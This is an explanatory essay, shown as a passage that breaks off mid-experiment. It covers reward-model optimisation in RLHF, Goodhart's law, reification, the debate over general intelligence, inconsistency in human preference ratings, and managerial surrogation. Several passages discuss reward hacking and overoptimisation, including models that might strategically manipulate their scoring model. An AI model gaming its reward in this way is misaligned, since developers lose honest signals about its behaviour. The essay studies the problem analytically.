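# Goodhart's Law and Reification in Reward-Model Optimisation

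## Reward models, Goodhart's law and reification

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. Developers fit it to comparisons in which people chose between answers, then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The developers' intended objective is what they want from the language model, such as answers that really help. Nobody can observe that directly, so training raises the score instead, and the score used this way is called the proxy reward.

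A characteristic failure of this kind of training is that the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. The usual explanation is Goodhart's law, an adage from monetary economics about measures that people use for control. Another explanation is reification, the philosophers' term for treating an abstraction or a measurement as if it were the thing it stands for. Reification is a mistake that somebody makes, but a score can stop tracking the quality of the answers during training even if nobody makes that mistake. Popular accounts present Goodhart's law as an effect of reification because the two ideas overlap.

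### From comparisons to a score

A language model that has only learned to predict text tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

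OpenAI's InstructGPT set the early pattern for that further training. The developers first tuned the model on roughly 10,000 example answers, mostly written by people. They then fitted a reward model to comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts. Finally, they trained the language model against the reward model on 31,000 prompts. Leading developers now run many more rounds. They train against automatic checkers where a program can verify the result, as in mathematics and code, and still use reward models fitted to preferences for qualities that no program can check.

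Comparisons suit requests that have no single correct answer. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. No fact settles which poem is better, but a reader can usually say which one they like more. The reward model has to learn from many such choices how to score any answer, including ones nobody has compared. It is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs one number.

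The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and let d be the difference r(A) − r(B). The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 0.82, so the model predicts that A would win about 82 comparisons in 100. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.20 if the person chose A and about 1.70 if they chose B. If they chose B, the next adjustment to the network narrows the gap between the two scores.

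The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82, so a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own. The size of the difference reflects how reliably people choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. If every rater notices a slight advantage but half of them miss a serious one, the slight advantage produces the larger difference in scores.

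### Training against the score

The language model in training is the policy: a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. At each step the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring answers more probable. Most developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the policy they started with. The quantity that training maximises is then

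average score − β × KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio between each possible answer's new probability and its old one. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and it grows quickly when the trained policy puts a lot of probability on answers that the starting policy almost never gave. The constant β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

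Lambert derives the best policy under this objective, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the two answers from before, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, are the only possible ones and start out equally likely. With β at 1, training should raise the probability of A from 50% to 82%, at a KL divergence of 0.22. Halving β raises it to 95%, at a divergence of 0.50.

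Errors in the score enter the same exponent. If the two answers were equally good and the whole advantage of 1.5 came from a quirk of the reward model, the policy would still move to 95%. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not affect whether it moves in the right direction.

Best-of-n sampling is a cruder way of using a reward model, and it leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It draws n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Raising n or lowering β increases the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the process selects for high proxy reward. Reinforcement learning usually moves the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n does.

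### Goodhart's law and its wordings

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. In the early 1970s central banks had begun to set targets for a monetary aggregate, a statistical total of money in an economy. They hoped to be able to manage the aggregate, and it had moved steadily with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. Each country tended to choose the aggregate with the most stable record. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and that the breakdowns were worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. Britain had changed its own system in 1971, and Goodhart calls the experience troublesome in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of the Sydney paper. He concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse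 once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He meant this as a throwaway line and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell made a related claim about social statistics, in versions that may go back to 1969. He argued that the more a quantitative indicator influences social decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the processes it should monitor. His example was the school achievement test. Scores are informative while teachers aim at general competence, but once they become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and the teaching suffers. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says that Campbell and Goodhart noticed the problem independently, Campbell first, and regards some forms of it as unavoidable given the nature of metrics.

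The sentence that people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from either of them. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She cited Keith Hoskin, who had put the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in a 1996 book chapter on accountability. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives the same history and notes that attempts to turn the saying into mathematics are recent. Machine-learning texts are often imprecise about these sources. For example, Lambert's *Over Optimization* quotes Goodhart's own words but cites Hoskin for Strathern's.

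Strathern's rewording also changed the claim. Goodhart's claim was about a relationship between two quantities. A statistic can still measure the money stock accurately after a central bank starts using it to set policy, but the link between the money stock and inflation failed in the 1970s. Strathern's sentence is about one measure and the quality it should track, which is closer to the situation of a reward model.

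In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways in which a proxy can fail under selection into four variants:

- Regressional: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the part of it that has nothing to do with the goal. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.
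- Extremal: selection reaches values far outside the range in which anyone observed the correlation, and out there the relationship is different.
- Causal: proxy and goal moved together, but the proxy was not what moved the goal, so an intervention on the proxy can leave the goal where it was.
- Adversarial: other agents, with aims of their own, game the proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies the scheme to reward models and illustrates the causal variant with answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues did not expect the adversarial variant in their own experiments because they judged their language models too weak for it, but they warned that this could change. A later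 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), includes strategic manipulation of the scoring model among the forms of reward hacking it catalogues.

None of the four variants requires anyone to hold a false belief about the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a model with no people in it, in which the measure M is the goal G plus an error. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same spread, candidates with an M of 4 have an average G of 2. Choosing the highest M still finds good candidates, though they are less good than they look, and Goodhart's law is very weak in this case. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge goal values, and among the top values of M, a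 higher M goes with a lower G. A process that kept choosing the highest M would do the same damage even if an observer knew all of this in advance.

### Reification

To reify is to make into a thing, from the Latin *res*. In *Science and the Modern World* (1925), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead named the corresponding error the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", which he described as "the accidental error of mistaking the abstract for the concrete". In his example from physics, scientists speak of a bit of matter as being simply at a place, without reference to its relations with other regions of space. Whitehead denied that anything in experience has such a location. In his view, we arrive at the simply located particle by abstraction, and the error is to think it was there before the abstraction.

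In *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), William James described a related error, which he called "vicious abstractionism". A person picks out one important feature of a concrete situation and classes the situation under it. This does little harm until the person treats the situation as "nothing but" that feature and acts as though all its other characteristics no longer existed.

Whitehead and James describe slightly different errors, and a developer can make either one with a reward score. A developer makes Whitehead's error by supposing that the reward model measures a quantity of helpfulness contained in an answer, as a thermometer measures temperature, when the score is a prediction about people's choices. A developer who makes James's error may know exactly what the score is, but still ignore everything else about the answers when deciding which model to release. Stephen Jay Gould's attack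 on intelligence testing is close to Whitehead's complaint. Accounting researchers study something more like James's error among managers, and call it surrogation.

Talking about a score as if it were a thing is not in itself a fallacy. "Helpfulness went up by half a point" is ordinary shorthand among people who know what they mean, and it becomes an error only when someone draws a conclusion or makes a decision that the number cannot support. As the game theorist Thomas Schelling pointed out, some abstractions become real because people share them. A line on a map, for example, is a national border because enough people treat it as one. Reward scores are different, because whether an answer helps the person who asked does not depend on what the developers believe about its score.

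People often explain Goodhart's law as a consequence of reification, meaning that someone mistakes a change in the measurement for a change in the phenomenon. For example, someone sees a school's test scores rise and concludes that its pupils know more. People do make this error, and it helps explain why they keep pushing a number up long after that has stopped doing any good. But it doesn't explain why the number stopped tracking the phenomenon.

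Goodhart's own case offers an explanation for that which doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. The central banks used the money stock as an intermediate variable for controlling inflation. They didn't have to think that money *was* inflation for the relationship to collapse. Goodhart points out that when the authorities change how they control something, the people they control usually gain an incentive to adjust their behaviour to meet the target. This is also the core of the Lucas critique, an argument in economics that relationships in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Goodhart adds that the authorities themselves may notice manipulation and let it pass so that they can claim a success. Officials who do this understand the difference between the measure and the goal.

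### Developer, reward model and policy

The word "mistake" fits the developer better than it fits the reward model or the policy. A developer who reads the training curve, decides when to stop and picks the version to release can mistake the reward model's score for the goal. The reward model may predict people's choices badly, but it has no separate idea of helpfulness to confuse with its score. Updates to the policy make high-scoring answers more probable whether or not anything inside the policy represents the score. Whether some trained models come to aim at their scores is an empirical question that the mechanics of the update do not settle.

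Reinforcement learning makes this mistake easy for developers because its formalism uses the reward to define the task. Lambert's textbook gives the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. In that problem, the policy with the most reward is the best one by definition, because the reward is a fixed part of the environment and the only standard for judging a policy. RLHF keeps the optimisation but replaces the environment's reward with a fitted network, which uses a finite sample of choices to estimate what people would prefer. This estimate can be wrong, and it is least reliable for answers unlike any in the sample, which strong optimisation tends to produce. In the equations, the estimate takes the place of the reward that defined the task, usually under the same letter r.

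Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the assumptions that came with the mathematics. One is that a higher score corresponds to better behaviour. Another is that rewards are stable, so the same action in the same situation always earns the same amount, whereas people's preferences drift. The term "value", which in reinforcement learning means expected future reward, is also easily confused with human values. They choose the name "reward model" because it describes the network's use as a target for optimisation without implying that the network accurately represents what people value.

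Lambert suspects that practitioners wrongly treat machine-learning losses as ground truths, and distinguishes the resulting failure, overoptimisation, from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, the model gets better at earning the proxy reward while the true objective falls. A developer who checked the policy on new prompts with the same reward model would therefore see nothing wrong.

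Wang and colleagues point out that agents in classical reinforcement learning also find ways to score well on hand-written rewards while defeating the designer's purpose, so the thermostat's reward is beyond question only within the formalism. For language models, they write the true objective and the proxy reward as two separate functions and call the difference between them the proxy gap. With Bradley–Terry scores, the size of that gap means little by itself, because adding a constant to all the scores changes none of the predictions. Adding a constant also does not affect their other criterion, which is whether the proxy ranks answers in the same order as the true objective.

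A developer's confusion of the score with the goal and optimisation pressure on the score can each occur alone. The central banks of the 1970s put pressure on a statistic without needing to mistake it for inflation. Someone who reads a single test result as the amount of intelligence in a child's head has made the mistake, even if nothing is pushing the result upwards. Each case should therefore be checked for both. What people said and decided is evidence of whether they confused the measure with the goal. There was pressure if some process, such as gradient updates, best-of-n selection or a bonus scheme, favoured high values.

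## One score for many judgements: intelligence tests and preference ratings

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by proposing a general factor of intelligence, *g*. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked *g* as a reification in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). The dispute that followed was about what the scores mean, not what happens when someone tries to raise them, so it shows reification without optimisation pressure. Reward models raise a similar question even before anyone trains a policy against them, namely whether one score per answer corresponds to anything in the people whose choices produced it.

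### How a general factor arises

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that summarise many correlations with a few dimensions, called factors. Suppose a large group of children take four tests, two verbal and two spatial, and their scores correlate as follows.

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Jigsaws | Mazes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reading | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
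| Jigsaws | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Mazes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

The simplest method, principal components, finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from child to child. Here it gives all four tests equal weight. The variance of this sum is the total of any row in the correlation table, 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.2, out of a total of 4 for the four tests. One number per child therefore accounts for 55% of the variance, and it correlates at 0.74 with every test. If the tests had been unrelated, no component would have accounted for more than 25%.

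The correlations in the table guarantee a large first component. For k tests with an average correlation of r, the first component accounts for at least (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. In the table r is 0.4, which gives exactly 55%, and for fifty tests with the same average it would be at least 41%. The formula holds whatever caused the correlations, so a researcher who finds a large general factor learns only that the tests correlate positively, which the table already showed.

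Gould argued that Spearman and later Cyril Burt mistook this mathematical axis for a real thing. In his view, they turned a "nebulous, socially defined concept" into an entity with a place in the brain and a definite degree of heritability, then ranked people by how much of it they had. He pointed out that *g* is equally consistent with some children doing well on most tests because they were born cleverer, or because they had good schools, enough to eat and books at home.

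He also argued that *g* depends on where the analyst puts the axes. In the example, the second component contrasts the verbal tests with the spatial ones and accounts for another 25% of the variance. If the analyst rotates both axes by 45 degrees, one correlates at 0.88 with the verbal tests and 0.17 with the spatial tests, while the other does the reverse. Together they still account for 80% of the variance, but they now represent two special abilities instead of a general factor. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone had rotated axes in this way in the 1930s. Gould concluded that there are no grounds for calling a factor real if it disappears in an equally good description of the same data.

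### The psychometricians' replies

In *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, John B. Carroll (1995), a leading factor analyst, agreed that factors are not things but denied that factor analysts usually think they are. He described factors as sources of variance or "latent traits" that help to explain what people do, much as mass and force help to explain physical events. Using a noun for a factor doesn't make it a physical object. Carroll wrote that any claim that a factor causes something is a hypothesis for later work to confirm or reject, and that factor analysis provides no evidence about how much heredity or environment contributes to the factor.

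Carroll's answer on rotation is stronger than Gould's readers might expect. Thurstone wanted each test to depend on as few factors as possible, which in the example means letting the factors correlate. Each test then correlates at 0.77 with its own group's factor, with no direct contribution from the other factor, and the verbal and spatial factors correlate with each other at 0.5. A second-order *g* can account for the correlation between the factors, and Thurstone himself came to accept such a factor. If *g* bears equally on both factors, it accounts for half of the variance that each test shares with the others. Carroll's estimate for real tests is also about half, though it varies considerably. Gould had written that a second-order *g* rarely accounts for more than a small percentage of the information, which Carroll called an egregious error.

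So rotation does not get rid of *g*, and Gould was wrong to rely on that argument. But his other point survives, since Carroll grants that finding a factor does not show what causes it. Carroll also cautions that a *g* computed from mostly verbal tests may lean towards verbal ability, and that the exact value of *g* depends slightly on the method. Psychometricians also disagree about whether *g* is a single trait or a composite of several. Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of *g* and the author of a long hostile review of Gould's book, co-wrote a 1991 paper that treated it as a composite.

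The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues have defended a more demanding realism, in which a model that explains scores by a latent variable makes sense only if the variable exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A researcher can believe that *g* is such a cause without committing a fallacy, but the correlations alone cannot support that claim.

### The same correlations without a common cause

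The table of correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose twenty mental processes vary independently and equally from child to child, and each test score is the sum of ten of them. The correlation between two tests is then the number of processes they share, divided by ten. To produce the table, the two verbal tests must share six processes, as must the two spatial tests, and each verbal test must share three with each spatial test. This happens if four processes each contribute to a different set of three tests, four contribute only to the two verbal tests, and four only to the two spatial tests. Of the remaining eight, four each contribute to a different pair of one verbal and one spatial test, and four each contribute to a different single test. A factor analyst would find exactly the same *g* as before, although no process contributes to all four tests.

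Kovacs and Conway (2019) defend a more developed theory of this type, called process-overlap theory. They conclude that IQ is a formative construct, not a reflective one. A construct is a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from indicators. A reflective construct produces its indicators, as the warmth of a room produces a thermometer reading, while a formative construct is made up of its indicators, as a price index is made up of the prices of bread, rent and fuel. A price index can be accurate and useful, but it would be odd to say that it makes bread more expensive. Kovacs and Conway regard IQ as an index of specific abilities.

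In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities correlate because they help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary finds reading easier, for example, and reading then enlarges the vocabulary. They called this mutualism and borrowed its mathematics from models of species that benefit one another. Each ability grows towards a limit of its own, and the other abilities lift it further. When growth ends,

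final level of an ability = its own limit + the sum of (strength of help × final level) over the other abilities

The same table can also arise without a common cause. If each child's four limits are independent, and the strength of help is about 0.31 within the verbal and spatial pairs and about 0.07 between them, the final levels correlate at very nearly 0.6 within pairs and 0.3 between them.

These explanations predict different effects from an intervention. A treatment that raised a single common cause would raise all four scores. In the overlap example, training one process raises at most three scores. Under mutualism, raising a child's own limit for vocabulary by one point would eventually raise reading by about 0.37 and each spatial ability by about 0.15. Scores collected at a single age cannot distinguish between these explanations, though records of how abilities develop can help.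 A school that reified *g* as a single cause might spend its money looking for a way to raise it, when the only things it could raise were vocabulary, reading and the other abilities.

### What a reward score would have to stand for

Reward models similarly compress many judgements into one score, but they use people's choices between answers, while factor analysis uses differences between people. The score predicts those choices to some degree, just as *g* predicts test results, but this does not show whether it also measures something the raters have in common.

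Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, identify three assumptions on which the usual reading of the score depends:

- Each rater has a preference about the answers.
- The rating task captures that preference.
- When raters disagree, combining their responses recovers the true signal.

Lambert and colleagues trace the assumption that preferences exist back to Aristotle. They also report that some economists consider preferences prohibitively hard to measure, because people have preferences about their own preferences and about other people's. A few behavioural economists argue that preferences don't exist at all, and that the word is a convenient summary of habits, perceived norms, duties and legal constraints. Kovacs and Conway take much the same position on IQ.

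### When majorities go round in a circle

Combining responses can fail even if every rater has clear and stable preferences. Suppose Ana ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences don't form a ranking. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

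Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same proportions to show that no single score can fit such choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds majority for A over B requires A to score 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than B. Likewise, B must score 0.69 higher than C, and C 0.69 higher than A. These three gaps add up to 2.08, but the differences between any three numbers, taken in a circle, always add up to zero.

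If the data contain each comparison equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every comparison. Raters who thought the answers equally good, or who tossed coins, would produce the same scores, so nobody could tell from the scores that Ana, Ben and Chloe each hold a definite view.

The fitted scores can also strongly predict the wrong preference. If the developers had not collected the comparison between A and C, scores of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C would fit the remaining choices perfectly. These scores imply that A would beat C 80% of the time, but two-thirds of the raters prefer C.

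Even without a cycle, the top score can go to an answer that most people like less than another. Dong and colleagues cite a result that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point for each rival a rater places below it. Suppose that three raters out of five rank A first, B second and C third, and the other two rank B first, C second and A third. A beats both rivals by three votes to two, but B gets seven Borda points and A gets six, so a reward model fitted to all the comparisons would score B higher. B may be a sensible compromise, because nobody ranks it last, but a developer would be wrong to describe it as the answer most people prefer.

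In practice a reward model scores a representation of the answer, a list of numbers computed by the network. Dong and colleagues show that a coarse representation merges answers that people can tell apart, so they get the same score, while a finer one separates them but exposes cycles in people's preferences that no score can fit. They prove that the avoidable part of the model's error is exactly the sum of the errors from merging and from cycles. This sum was often smallest for a representation of intermediate size, both on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers.

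It is less clear how often cycles matter for ordinary chatbot data. Dong and colleagues also cite a proof that, if nothing restricts the form of raters' preferences, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. But real raters agree about many answers, and answers that everyone ranks the same way cannot form a cycle, so the problem should be worst on contested questions.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

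Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether the responses are preferences at all, rather than how to aggregate them. They draw on survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many Americans gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. A second body of work holds that people often construct a preference when asked for one. For example, patients' choices change if a doctor describes a 10% mortality rate as a 90% survival rate.

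The paper sorts responses into four types and illustrates them with ratings from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. The paper reports 44 cases in which the same person gave clearly different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points on a 100-point scale and averaged 35.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example, with one person's scores | Cases |
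| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | A greeting returned with an ordinary greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot from whatever seems relevant | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion about the task, or inattention | A reply that merely repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
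| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A real attitude on which the rater wavers | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The table covers only inconsistent ratings, so it cannot include settled genuine preferences or show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The authors classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and the paper presents this as support for the scheme. The support is weak, since they chose that classification largely because they could think of no plausible preference about a greeting.

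The wider counts from PRISM are weaker evidence than the 44 exact repeats. Among 683 pairs of similar items rated by the same person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. Nearly all of those pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and a rater can fairly give different scores to different answers.

An analysis of the effect of wording used seven pairs of similar requests from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be. Three of the pairs were judged equivalent in substance, yet 17% of the paired ratings on those three differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, one request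 was plainly worse by the analysis's criteria, but 8% of the paired ratings rated it less harmful than the other by more than 15 points.

Averaging over raters helps with some of this. Although 22% of raters gave very different scores to two requests about finding flaws in an app, the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences cancelled out. For the reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would not have closed that gap, because people on the whole found one wording more alarming. A reward model fitted to such ratings would learn the effect of the wording along with the harm.

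### Removing the inconsistent raters

The more consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores 13.19 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. To measure consistency, the paper calculated how much each person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation expected if that person's ratings had been grouped at random. A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference. Most raters came out below 1, so their ratings were somewhat consistent within themes. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so developers could not use a questionnaire to screen raters for it.

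The authors then simulated panels of five raters who voted on whether each request scored above 50 for harm. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests. In an appendix, they report that panels of consistent raters changed 17 labels compared with panels drawn from everyone, while panels of inconsistent raters changed 11. They also write in the abstract that filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but that figure is the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much.

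The flips show that the choice of raters matters, but they are weaker evidence that the discarded ratings were not real preferences. Removing any half of the raters would probably flip some labels close to the threshold. The consistency measure is also biased. A rater who gave 95 to every request touching on child harm would score as highly consistent, while one who separated mild requests from severe ones would vary more within the theme and score lower. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, even if both raters knew exactly what they thought.

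Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their classifications are interpretations, since nobody can see what a rater was thinking, and a non-attitude can look just like a very unstable constructed preference. One researcher decided which of the seven pairs were equivalent and which request was worse in the others. The researchers call the 15-point and 30-point cut-offs conventional, although similar cut-offs gave similar results. They do not know whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model, or how common the problem is in the large datasets that developers use, where the same person seldom rates the same answer twice. They accept that many comparisons probably rest on stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one.

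The choice of datasets further limits the evidence. The raters in *PluriHarms* were all based in the United States and judged requests in English, not a model's answers. Both datasets also use scores out of 100, whereas developers usually fit reward models to comparisons. A person who uses the scale differently from week to week may still choose the same winner from a pair every time.

Consistency tests also miss differences in how raters interpret the question. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical, each can be perfectly consistent while measuring a different thing. Psychometricians call this a failure of measurement invariance. To detect it, researchers have to compare how groups of raters respond to the same items, or ask raters what they took the question to mean.

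### Reification is not the same as invalidity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Most of the evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms is about validity. If people rate a greeting at 10 on one day and 100 on another, their ratings are a poor measure of preference, whatever the developers believe about them.

Reification is an error in what people conclude from a measure, so it can happen even when the measure is accurate. A doctor whose thermometer is accurate to a tenth of a degree may still treat the number as the illness, give a drug to bring down the fever, and send an infected patient home. A better thermometer wouldn't prevent that mistake. A nurse who knows that a thermometer reads half a degree low, on the other hand, can add half a degree each time and make no mistake.

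In reward models, too, reification is a separate problem from poor validity. Developers might know that their raters reward confident prose, and use the score only to filter out incoherent answers. That score would have poor validity as a measure of helpfulness, but nobody would have reified it. Other developers might have excellent data from careful raters, but reify the score by concluding from a half-point rise that users' lives are going better. Repeated items, clearer instructions and better-chosen raters can improve a score's validity, but they could also encourage reification, because people more easily forget what a measure leaves out when the measure is good.

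Ghafouri and colleagues also make a charge of reification. They write that the field mostly treats human values as fixed quantities in people's heads that can be read off. Carroll's reply to Gould applies here too. A developer can use the word "preference" for whatever predicts a choice without claiming that there is a quantity in anyone's head. To support the charge, a critic would have to find decisions that make sense only if such a quantity exists, such as fitting a separate reward model to each person using ratings that the same person would not repeat.

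### If rating creates the preference

The evidence that people construct preferences when asked gives a reason to object to any talk of reification here. If no preference exists beforehand, the rating doesn't measure one, and there may be nothing else to confuse the rating with. Thomas Schelling's point about shared abstractions such as borders seems to support this objection, since a preference may likewise become real when a person expresses it.

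The objection is partly right. If a reader likes one poem about a goldfish better than another at the moment of reading, there may be no deeper fact about which they prefer. It would then be a mistake to look for a hidden true preference and call the rating an error. Similarly, Ghafouri and colleagues allow that if a person chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can treat that as a weak preference and defensibly train on it.

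But even in that case the preference is a pattern over many contexts, and a single rating is one sample of it. The person who gave the reply about Kanye West a rating of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another may have constructed a real judgement each time. A reward model has to give that reply one score, and a developer who reads the score as the person's view of the reply still mistakes it for a stable view that the person doesn't have.

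Schelling's border is also a poor comparison because it is a convention. Border guards, mapmakers and travellers all know where the line is, and each acts on it because the others do. Raters usually work alone and do not see one another's choices, so their ratings do not form a convention of that kind.

The objection also assumes that developers ultimately want to satisfy preferences, but whether an answer helps often depends on facts outside the rating. One person in PRISM scored the same explanation of the rules for burying a geocache at 89 and at 15, though it was accurate both times. The instructions for disabling a reactor's safety systems were still harmful after a rater gave them 0. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. The patients' ratings would accurately reflect real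 comfort, but a developer would be wrong to take them as evidence that the patients were getting better.

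## Managers who act on the measure as if it were the goal

A company that wants satisfied customers cannot observe satisfaction directly, so it may survey them and judge its managers by the average score. If the managers then treat the score as if it were satisfaction itself, accounting researchers call this surrogation. Researchers can study it in experiments by giving people a goal and an imperfect measure of that goal, then seeing which one guides their decisions.

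Choi, Hecht and Tayler named this phenomenon surrogation in *Lost in Translation* (2012). By their definition, managers who surrogate fail to fully appreciate that a measure only represents a goal, and "act as though the measures were the construct of interest". The definition covers both belief and behaviour, but an experimenter can observe only behaviour. A manager who fully understands the difference between the measure and the goal may act the same way for the money, which accounting researchers call gaming.

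### Paying for the measure

Choi and colleagues based their predictions on attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager who should be asking whether customers are happy asks whether the survey score went up. This switch is easier when the company pays for that score alone than when it also pays for repeat purchases and a low number of complaints, because several numbers can't replace the goal as easily as one can. In two experiments, as Choi and colleagues had predicted, people surrogated more when their pay depended on one measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several measures of the same goal.

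*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) compared performance pay with fixed pay. Standing in for managers were 80 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Just over half had more than ten years' work experience. Each played the general manager of a town's water treatment plant and chose among nine ways to cut the cost of treating the water. All nine met the numerical safety standard but could lower the quality of the water, which could seriously affect babies, the very old and the sick. About half the participants received a flat $5 for the decision, and the others received 20% of the plant's savings, converted from an experimental currency.

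Akinyele numbered the options from one to nine and counted a higher choice as more surrogation. The average choice was 6.98 under performance pay and 4.56 under fixed pay, a gap of about one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Participants who were told the city council was rigid averaged 6.03, and those who were told it was flexible averaged 5.58. Chance could easily explain this difference (p = 0.345), although a sample of 80 could miss a moderate effect.

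The bonus clearly changed what people chose, but this doesn't show that they lost sight of the water. A participant who understood the danger to babies and wanted the extra dollars would have made the same choice. Akinyele writes that managers may surrogate consciously, which is hard to reconcile with the original definition. The same problem affects one of the paper's examples, in which lecturers raise their students' grades near the end of term to get better teaching evaluations. They do this because they know that grades affect evaluations, and they need not confuse a good evaluation with good teaching.

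### Surrogation and gaming in a chess experiment

One way to separate the two is to stop rewarding the measure and see whether people still favour it. Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* describes a 2019 experiment in which the accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley did this with experienced chess players. The players looked at chess positions and bet on which side would win. They also saw the material count, a simple measure based only on the pieces left on the board. The engine score, a better but more complex measure, also accounts for where the pieces stand.

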